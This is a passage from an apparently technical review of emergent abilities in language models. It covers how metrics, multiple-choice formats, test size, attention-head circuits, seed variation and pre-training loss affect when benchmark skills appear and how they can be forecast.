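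Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. This suggests one way a plateau could form. A model that learns that the Earth's core is made of some mineral or metal will give more probability to "basalt", "iron" and "quartz" alike, so its log-probability for "iron" improves while its accuracy stays flat. The correlations show only that scores on single questions are hard to predict from compute, not that they rise suddenly. A benchmark score jumps only if the model starts answering many questions correctly at about the same time.

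A soft metric helps less with multiple choice than with exact match. The Brier score, a common soft metric, adds up the squared differences between the share of probability the model gives each option and the ideal share, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. An even spread over four options scores 0.75, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2. The Brier score isn't all-or-nothing, but it still depends on the wrong options, so it cannot restore the correlation lost when the program divides by the total probability of all the options.

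### Answering with a letter

In the lettered format, a model can have learned the material and still score at chance. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chose A almost regardless of the question. Its accuracy was nearly perfect when A was right and nearly zero otherwise. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that always chooses A scores 25%, regardless of what it has learned.

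Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU in both the cloze and lettered formats throughout its training. The cloze score was informative early in training, while the lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens. Later the lettered score overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. Cloze scoring also has limits for strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% on ARC Challenge in the cloze format and 93.7% in the lettered format.

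The delay can be much longer in a small model. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 11 trillion tokens. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) notes that this model's lettered MMLU score rose above 25% only after 6 trillion tokens. Yet when Ben Allal's team trained models of the same size on 350 billion tokens to compare datasets, they scored between 35.5% and 37.5% on MMLU, almost certainly in the cloze format. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), which followed both scores in a model of similar size, also recommends cloze for tracking progress during pre-training.

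In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt give the best evidence that format can change when scores start to rise. They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted the scores with a curve that stays at chance up to some amount of compute and then rises with the logarithm of compute. For models trained before November 2023, the MMLU curve began to rise at about 10²² FLOPs. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. After 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a seventeenth of the compute. A straight line against log compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after. They used ordinary accuracy throughout, so the earlier rise was not caused by switching from a hard metric to a soft one.

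Those examples total roughly 20 million tokens, less than 0.01% of a Pythia model's pre-training data. That is too little to teach much of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the models probably learned mainly how to take the test. Two comparisons support this. At equal compute, newer models beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU with lettered answers, but there was no significant gap in cloze format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which usually use cloze, also showed no significant gap until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered answers, which produced a large one.

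Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also got GSM8K scores to start rising at smaller model sizes, but they did so by fine-tuning on about 600,000 mathematics examples. Fine-tuning on that many examples may well teach arithmetic reasoning itself, so this result is weaker evidence that the base models already had the skill.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that learning is less orderly than a model first learning a fact and then learning to express it in each format. They tested 230 facts, such as capital cities and official languages, at 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They defined a format's onset as the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

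| Format | Onset |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | Step 70,000 |
| Open question | Step 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 |
| Choosing the option that is not correct | Step 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | The long-context stage, after the main pre-training |

The first three onsets are only one checkpoint apart, or about 14,000 steps, so their order may not mean much. The gap between ordinary and negated multiple choice is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Facts also did not carry over reliably between formats. In 48% of the cases that allowed a test, the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, but failed on that fact in the second. A cloze score is therefore an earlier signal than a lettered one, but it doesn't measure only what the model knows.

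### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score also stays flat when gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 56 models of different sizes. They scored each answer as −(1 − s)², where s is the correct option's share of the probability, so a perfect answer scores zero. They then ranked MMLU's questions by the average score of the models below the emergence threshold and divided the questions into ten groups.

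Performance on the hardest questions got worse with scale before it improved, while performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so overall performance barely changed. The threshold was near the point where performance on the easy questions began to rise again, after which both groups improved. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-Bench tasks.

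One of their hard questions asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat does *not* flow. Small models assigned an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "not", and only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". A somewhat better model may choose this wrong answer more often, because it has learned some physics but doesn't process the negation correctly. A still better model does, and its score recovers. Wu and Lo suggest that the results on easy questions reflect double descent, a known pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

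A simpler explanation may be that some of the easy questions look easy only because small models prefer the letter A. Their example asks roughly how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The options run from 90% (A) down to 30% (D), the right answer is A, and small models gave the four options 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%. As this preference fades, models would do worse on questions whose answer is A and better on the others, so some of the cancelling would happen without any change in knowledge. This is a conjecture, but it fits what GPT-2 did.

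Wu and Lo used this pattern to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It fits separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, extends both curves, averages them and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and a Persian question-answering task, its forecasts of the rise were more accurate than those of a standard S-shaped curve. However, Wu and Lo identified each threshold by eye from the full accuracy curve. A forecaster who has only the flat part of the curve would not know where the threshold lies.

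### What a test of a given size can detect

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports an MMLU score of 24.25 ± 0.36% for the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, and the formula gives the same error. The table applies the formula to four-option tests of three sizes, matching GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), GSM8K and MMLU. GSM8K questions have free-form answers, so only the benchmark's size is relevant here.

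| Questions | Benchmark of this size | Standard error at 25% | Score two standard errors above chance | True accuracy that passes this mark four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 3.1 points | 31.2% | 34% |
| 1,319 | GSM8K | 1.2 points | 27.4% | 28.4% |
| 14,042 | MMLU | 0.37 points | 25.7% | 26.0% |

Test size alone can shift an onset substantially. Suppose true accuracy starts at 25% and rises 2 percentage points with every 100 billion tokens. The improvement would be detectable, by the standard in the last column, after about 50 billion tokens on a test with 14,042 questions and after about 450 billion on a test with 198.

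On free-form tests, small samples hide progress differently, because a model that is rarely right can score zero. A model with p = 0.7 on 20-token answers gets 0.08% of them right, or about one question on a 1,319-question test. A score of zero on that test is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.2%, and a zero on 198 questions is compatible with about 1.5%. This is why Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo needed extra problems to show that small models could do any arithmetic.

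Noise can also make an onset appear earlier than it is. A model that is only guessing has about a 2.5% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above chance at any one checkpoint. If its guesses at different checkpoints are independent, it has about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in 50 checkpoints. An onset should therefore be identified from several consecutive scores. Searching many tasks for jumps creates the same problem. BIG-Bench's 220 tasks, roughly 40 metrics per task and 10 model families give almost 90,000 possible curves, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo warn that some will look emergent by chance.

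Two checkpoints usually answer the same questions, so a comparison between them can be more precise than the table suggests. The precision depends on how many answers changed. If 30 of 198 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the gain is 5 points with a standard error of about 3.6, which is inconclusive. Gu and colleagues expect that beyond about 1,000 questions, differences in prompt format will outweigh the precision gained by adding more.

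### Jumps that remain under soft metrics

A forecaster cannot tell from a smooth soft metric alone when the hard metric will rise. On 20-token answers, 50% accuracy requires a per-token probability p of about 0.966. If the forecast of p is off by 2 points, the predicted accuracy will be 33% or 75% instead. For multiple choice, the forecaster would also have to predict how much probability the model gives the wrong options on each question.

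The all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit may be useless. A model that learns gradually can therefore become useful quite suddenly.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp improvement in MMLU Brier scores between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. Wu and Lo's continuous score also still rose steeply on MMLU and arithmetic, but not on the Persian task.

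Answer format probably explains much of this for MMLU, but it doesn't explain the arithmetic jump. A model that hasn't learned to connect letters with answers will give the right letter no extra probability, so a soft metric computed from the letters stays flat as well. In Dominguez-Olmedo's experiments, cloze scoring gave smoother curves even when the metric was ordinary accuracy. If so, the MMLU jump is a real change in the model, but mostly in its ability to take lettered tests, and it is weak evidence of when the model learned the history or law in the questions.

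Other supposed counterexamples depend on metrics that are less gradual than they seem. Berti and colleagues cite French–English translation as a task where performance jumps even with partial credit. One of the results they mention used BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the model's translation with those in a reference. In its usual form, BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a translation with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo give the example of a perfect three-word answer that scores zero for this reason.

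Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is good evidence against a single threshold for all models, but weak evidence against sharp rises within a model family. If families improve at different scales, pooling them would produce a gradual curve even if every family's scores jumped.

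Scoring rules less easily explain abrupt changes in measures that have no cut-off. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. On an addition task, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs differing only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters under a continuous error score, so right-or-wrong marking cannot be the only cause of the split.

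## Why a skill can appear suddenly, and at different times in identical runs

Some jumps remain when the metric changes, so part of their cause must lie inside the model. Researchers have traced several of these jumps to attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They have also found that models trained with the same recipe can acquire a skill at very different times, and some never do.

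### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers that each have several attention heads. At every token, a head scores the tokens so far for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then passes on information from those tokens, mixed in proportion to their weights. An untrained head spreads its weights almost evenly, while a trained one may put nearly all its weight on one token, such as the one just before the current token.

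An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the same text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. To predict "Dursley" from the earlier passage, the model needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information from each token into the next, so the position of "Dursley" holds a record that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head in the later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Dursley". A single layer can't do this, because a head's attention score for a token depends only on that token and the current one.

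In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They counted a head as an induction head if it behaved this way on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. They also measured how much each model gained from context by comparing its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. At nearly every model size, the gain was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve, and a scoring rule can't have produced it because loss is a soft metric.

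Two interventions suggest that the heads caused the gain. Olsson's team altered the architecture so that a single head could match on a token's predecessor directly. One-layer models had never shown the gain, as expected if it takes two heads in sequence, but with this change they developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed induction heads from small, trained attention-only models, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. They did not do this for their largest models, where the evidence is mostly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, where the loss fell suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit formed.

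The skill plausibly appears abruptly because the parts of the circuit are of little use separately. While an induction head spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens, the useful token contributes only about 0.2% of the head's output, so better copying does little to improve the model's predictions. Until the head copies well, attending to the right token also does little. Once both have improved slightly, further improvement in either one helps more, and progress accelerates.

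Almost all of Olsson's models saw the same text in the same order, so their similar timing doesn't show that timing is independent of the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, with 45 more Pythia models trained to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. Across seeds and sizes, the models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, close to Olsson's window. Van der Wal and colleagues did not check for induction heads in each run, but the match suggests that induction heads form at a fairly regular time, which would make them unusually good candidates for forecasting.

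### How many jumps can add up to a smooth loss

Most skills leave no bump in the loss curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn knowledge and skills in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They assumed that the share of tokens for which the k-th quantum matters follows a power law:

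p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The exponent α sets how quickly the shares shrink, and the zeta function ζ only makes them add up to one. Suppose the loss on the tokens that need a quantum drops from b to a as soon as the model learns it. After n quanta, the average loss is a plus (b − a) times the total share of the quanta still missing. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

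This is a smooth power law, although each step is a jump. If α is 0.4, the most common quantum matters for about 32% of tokens and the hundredth for about 0.05%. Learning the hundredth therefore lowers the average loss by only 0.0005 × (b − a).

In the model, if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the tenth takes 25 times as long as the first and the hundredth about 630 times as long. A skill that is rarely needed to predict the training text will therefore appear late, even if it is no harder than the others.

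Michaud's team showed that this can happen in an artificial case. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly.

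Language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta, but acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops may also have been noise. When they grouped tokens that affected a small model's parameters in similar ways, one group involved continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

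Later work supports parts of this explanation. Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Exposure to specific phrases also affects when a skill appears. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* split BLiMP questions by whether the exact phrase that decides the answer had occurred in the training text. For five of the six grammatical phenomena that allowed a comparison, models reached 80% accuracy on questions with familiar phrases before they did on questions with unfamiliar ones.

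Frequency alone doesn't determine when a model learns something, because runs on the same data can learn it at different times. Michaud's theory also treats the quanta as independent, but many skills depend on others.

### Waiting for the last sub-skill

A model that can carry digits but cannot yet line up columns will still fail at long addition. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of dependence in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using image generators, where they could track each sub-skill separately. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. They trained a model on some combinations of shape, color and size, then asked it for a small blue triangle, which differed from every training picture in at least two of these properties.

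The model learned shapes and sizes early but tended to make everything red, the more common colour in its training pictures. It could produce blue in combinations close to the training pictures after about 20 passes through the data, but could produce a small blue triangle only after about 40. Okawa's team scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Poor colour accuracy therefore kept the score low, and the score rose sharply when colour improved. Exact-match scoring of a long answer involves similar arithmetic, but here the model really did lack one of the abilities.

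They also describe a simple model of the delay. If a run has probability p of learning each sub-skill at any given step and never forgets one, the probability that it has all n of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For p = 0.01, this gives the following waiting times.

| Sub-skills needed | Steps until 10% of runs have them all | Until 50% | Until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
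| 4 | 82 | 183 | 363 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |

Composition clearly delays the skill, and it also lengthens the rise from 10% to 90%, which takes about 220 steps with one sub-skill and 300 with ten. The rise looks steeper mainly relative to the long wait before it, particularly on the logarithmic axes that researchers often use. The formula also implies that identical runs will acquire the skill at different times by chance. With ten sub-skills, the fastest tenth of runs acquire it before step 157 and the slowest tenth after step 454.

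Okawa and colleagues warn against applying results from such a simple system directly to large models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, however, cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who found evidence in language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The assumption that models learn sub-skills independently is probably too simple for language, where learning one sub-skill often helps with learning the next.

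### The same skills in fifty Pythia runs

Baherwani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that when a skill appears in a training run is partly random. They tested the fifty Pythia runs on four elementary skills, using mainly a single prompt for each skill.

| Skill | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string | Some smaller runs never managed it |
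| In-context repetition | Complete a word already seen in the prompt, such as "atten" followed by "tion" | Appeared early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list | Appeared earlier in larger models |
| Indirect object identification | Work out that John gave something to Mary, not to John | Often missing even in models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) |

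To date each onset, Baherwani's team first checked whether the final checkpoint gave the right answer. If it did, they tested a checkpoint midway through the run, kept the half that contained the change from wrong to right, and repeated the process. They placed the onset at the midpoint between the last failing checkpoint and the first successful one. This search works only if a model keeps a skill once it has it, which they report was true in their tests.

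Across the four skills, larger models succeeded earlier on average and in more of their runs, but runs of the same size differed widely in when they succeeded. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the change was abrupt under a soft metric too. However, neighbouring checkpoints are mostly about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken up to the whole interval.

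Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the earlier checkpoint failed because of where its heads attended. They ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded each head's attention weights. They then ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before it, replaced one head's attention weights with the recorded ones, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The earlier checkpoint kept all its own parameters, including those that determine what information each head passes on. After testing every head, they replaced the attention weights of the 16 heads that had raised the probability most, all at once.

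This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. No single head was responsible, and replacing more heads gave a larger improvement. In the copying task, two of the heads had changed from attending almost uniformly to forming an induction circuit, in which one attends to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. In the John and Mary task, one head had given much of its attention to "John" and then shifted most of it to "Mary".

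The experiment is good evidence that the rest of the network was nearly ready and that attention was limiting performance. It probably overstates how much the skill depends on the heads, because the team chose them by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. It also doesn't explain why the attention patterns formed when they did rather than thousands of steps earlier.

Testing a skill with a single prompt can make it look more reliable than it is. All ten runs at 410 million parameters solved the main copying prompt, but only seven solved every copying prompt in a follow-up test. Within a run, the skill also appeared at different times on different prompts. The 16 most helpful attention heads for one prompt overlapped with those for another by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. Baherwani's team suggest that a model may learn a procedure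 once but learn separately when to use it. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would then average over many onset times, so its score would rise more gradually than the probability of a correct answer on any one question.

### Why some attention patterns take so long to learn

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani's team used artificial tasks for which they had chosen the pattern themselves. In one, the model read a random string of 16 bits and produced 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. Adding a few bits is easy, so the main difficulty was finding the right ones.

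The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. Each step coincided with the model learning the rule for one output bit. In one case examined closely, two attention heads began to focus on the relevant inputs at the same moment. Runs with different seeds learned the rules in different orders and at different times.

They then varied the length of the string and the number of relevant bits. With 8 bits, the model could learn every version. With 16, it struggled most when about half the bits were relevant, and with 32 it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them. The number of possible combinations roughly explains this. There are 70 ways to choose 4 bits from 8, 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32, but only one way to choose all the bits in a string.

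The other task tested the effect of context length more cleanly. The model saw successive states of a row of coloured cells, in which each cell's next colour depended on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The team lengthened the row without changing this local pattern, so the relevant cells became a smaller part of the context. Plateaus grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the team added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. A similar bonus let models learn the 16-bit task with eight relevant inputs in under 1,000 steps, while models without it made almost no progress in 10,000. These results are the clearest evidence that finding the attention pattern causes the delay.

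More heads improved learning on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches for a useful pattern separately. This would help explain why larger models, which usually have more heads, acquire skills earlier and more reliably. It would also make the timing random. In the simplest case, where the search has the same small chance of success at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about equal to its mean. Doubling the number of heads would halve both.

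Enlarging the model by adding layers, however, did not help on the bit task and often made learning much worse. The artificial patterns also depend on position, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content. The results show that long contexts can delay a skill by a large factor, but they do not show how long the delay would be for arithmetic or programming in a real pre-training run.

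### Two clusters of outcomes

If the time of onset varies between runs, at any fixed stopping point some runs will have the skill and others won't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measured this split with far more seeds than are affordable for a large model. For each of many model sizes, the researchers trained 200 small transformers to add numbers and 250 to count from one number to another. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

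At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, with some runs handling the longer problems well and others mostly failing. The clusters on the addition task remained under a continuous score, the loss on each answer's worst token. By choosing different seeds, the researchers could draw a graph that rose suddenly with model size or one that rose almost in a straight line.

Differences between runs can make a jump look larger than the change in the average score. Suppose successful runs score 80% and all others score 0%, and that a larger model raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6. The mean score rises from 16% to 48%, while the median rises from 0% to 80%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size could see the score rise from 0% to 80%, fall from 80% to 0%, or stay at either value.

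| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | What the laboratory would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 48% | The skill emerges suddenly with scale |
| Fails | Fails | 32% | Neither size is large enough |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 12% | The smaller size is already sufficient |
| Succeeds | Fails | 8% | The skill gets worse with scale |

Every row describes the same underlying change. A run that scores 80% can do something that a failed run can't, but the chance of getting such a run changes gradually.

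The chance of success can also start rising abruptly. In the addition experiment, no run generalised below a certain size, and then a separate cluster of successful runs suddenly appeared. This happened at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the skill. Success became the most common outcome only in larger models, so a study with one run per size would tend to overestimate how large a model must be. Even three runs would all fail about half the time if each had a 0.2 chance of success.

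On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models became wider, while the accuracy of the successful runs kept improving. The average dipped only because runs became less likely to succeed. This could also explain some published cases in which larger models do worse, but showing it would require training with several seeds at each size.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also looked for clusters on MMLU. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated reruns. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. For each mixture, they did this 80 times with different random values.

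| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Outcome for the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All 80 runs around or above 25% |

With the 10% mixture, the runs still formed two clusters when the researchers used a soft metric, the negative log-probability of the correct answer. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. If there were really only one peak, a departure this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. Loss on the training text, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs. Two runs can therefore have similar training loss even when only one of them does well on the benchmark.

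However, the MMLU split is weak evidence that the underlying knowledge appears at random, because the experiment mostly measured whether a damaged model had relearned the format. The runs near 0% scored far below guessing, so they were failing to give a valid answer. This agrees with Dominguez-Olmedo's finding that format accounts for much of the MMLU jump.

The comparison between model sizes is weaker still. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model performed consistently around or above chance with the 10% mixture, but it made five passes through the data, while the smaller model made only two. According to the paper's appendix, the larger model also had only 20 runs per mixture, a quarter as many as the smaller one.

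Larger models can also vary more between seeds. In another experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb. Only the second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a correct question. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, which suggests that they followed neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra capacity let every six-layer model settle on one rule, and the seed influenced which one.

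### Seed variation in larger models

The experiments with hundreds of seeds used very small models, and the fifty Pythia runs used models with at most 410 million parameters. Several studies of ordinary benchmarks suggest that average scores vary much less than single skills do. Van der Wal's team found similar average accuracy across seeds at each Pythia size. The only clear outliers were two of the ten largest runs, both of which had loss spikes.

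Runs with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It settled at about 0.5. Two runs can therefore earn nearly the same score while differing on many of the questions they get right. This may be because each run acquired a different set of small skills, but it could also happen if the models were close to guessing on many questions.

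At a more realistic size, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in their initial parameter values. The last column of the table shows how much scores would vary if a model answered each question independently, with the average chance of success on every one.

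| Benchmark | Average final score | Standard deviation across ten seeds | Expected from independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.12 points | 0.46 points |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5% | 0.12 points | 0.41 points |
| ARC Challenge | 39.7% | 0.87 points | 1.43 points |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.52 points | 0.55 points |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.75 points | 2.53 points |
| MMLU, lettered format | 25.9% | 0.49 points | 0.37 points |

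These runs show no sign of forming two clusters. If half had scored 0% on GSM8K and half 8%, the standard deviation would have been about 4 points instead of half a point. On HellaSwag and cloze MMLU, the runs were even closer together than independent draws would be, presumably because the same questions were easy or hard for all ten. One run at this size therefore seems fairly safe for measuring a broad benchmark on which scores are already rising steadily. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similarly close average benchmark scores of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% for three seeds that changed both the initial parameters and the data order, although their BLiMP scores differed by up to 1.6 points.

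This evidence doesn't show how much onset varies in large models. Lettered MMLU, the benchmark in the table most likely to jump, was still at chance when Madaan's ten runs ended. The team also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its lettered score jumped at around 800 billion tokens under both accuracy and a soft metric. With only one such run, we can't tell whether another seed would have jumped at 780 billion tokens or at 1.2 trillion. Measuring that spread would require several runs that continue past the jump, with checkpoints close enough together to show when it happened in each.

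## Forecasting accuracy from loss and compute

A laboratory can predict the loss of a large run from small ones. If loss determined benchmark scores, the laboratory could predict those scores from the same small runs. Most forecasting methods start from evidence that loss partly determines scores. Models trained on the same text tend to have similar capabilities at the same loss, whatever their size.

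### Equal loss, similar scores

Xia's 2022 comparison of OPT models suggested that models with the same loss get similar benchmark scores, whatever their size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* later reported a larger test. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of one mixture, four parts English to one part Chinese. They tested a checkpoint on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. For each benchmark, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model late in its run therefore scored about as well as a large model that had reached the same loss much earlier.

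Checkpoints from the middle of a run are saved before the learning-rate schedule ends, so Du's team also trained 28 smaller models to completion, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. The results for these models mostly fell on the same curves.

Scores on eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, improved from the start of training. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three large models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

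This definition covers model scale and training time together, because a model's size determines how soon, if ever, it reaches a given loss. The unrounded constants from Besiroglu's team give the following estimates of when a model reaches a loss of 2.2 on the text they analysed.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | More than 20 trillion | More than 10²³ FLOPs |
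| 3 billion | About 260 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| 30 billion | About 41 billion | 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs |

The 2.2 threshold does not transfer to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Du's team suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size. For MMLU, 2.2 is probably the loss at which this training mixture had taught the models to handle lettered answers, since Dominguez-Olmedo's team could change when MMLU scores began to rise with a little training on multiple-choice questions. That explanation does not work for GSM8K, and it is unclear why its threshold coincides with MMLU's.

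Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what can shift the relation between loss on general text and loss on a benchmark. They measured benchmark loss as the model's error on the correct answer, given the question. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they fitted

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where L_text is the loss on general text, E_text and E_test are the lowest losses a model could reach on each, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. They then changed one part of the training at a time. Model size, context length, learning rate and its schedule made almost no difference to the curve. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference, and neither did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design that has no attention heads. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially.

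Their comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows both results. Each cell gives the number for Mamba first and for a Llama-style transformer second, and lower numbers are better.

| Training text | Average loss on five general texts | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 / 3.58 | 3.01 / 3.02 | 3.94 / 3.96 | 2.14 / 2.24 |
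| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 / 3.58 | 2.94 / 2.95 | 3.73 / 3.76 | 5.04 / 5.33 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 3.41 / 3.41 | 3.23 / 3.26 | 4.14 / 4.18 | 4.51 / 4.46 |

The two designs have similar results within each row. From the first row to the second, the average loss on general text barely changes, but the error on MMLU answers more than doubles, while HellaSwag and PIQA improve slightly. The MMLU column warrants some caution because slightly smaller models trained on FineWeb-Edu had MMLU losses of 3.26 and 3.52. Those models still did much better than models of the same size trained on the other two datasets.

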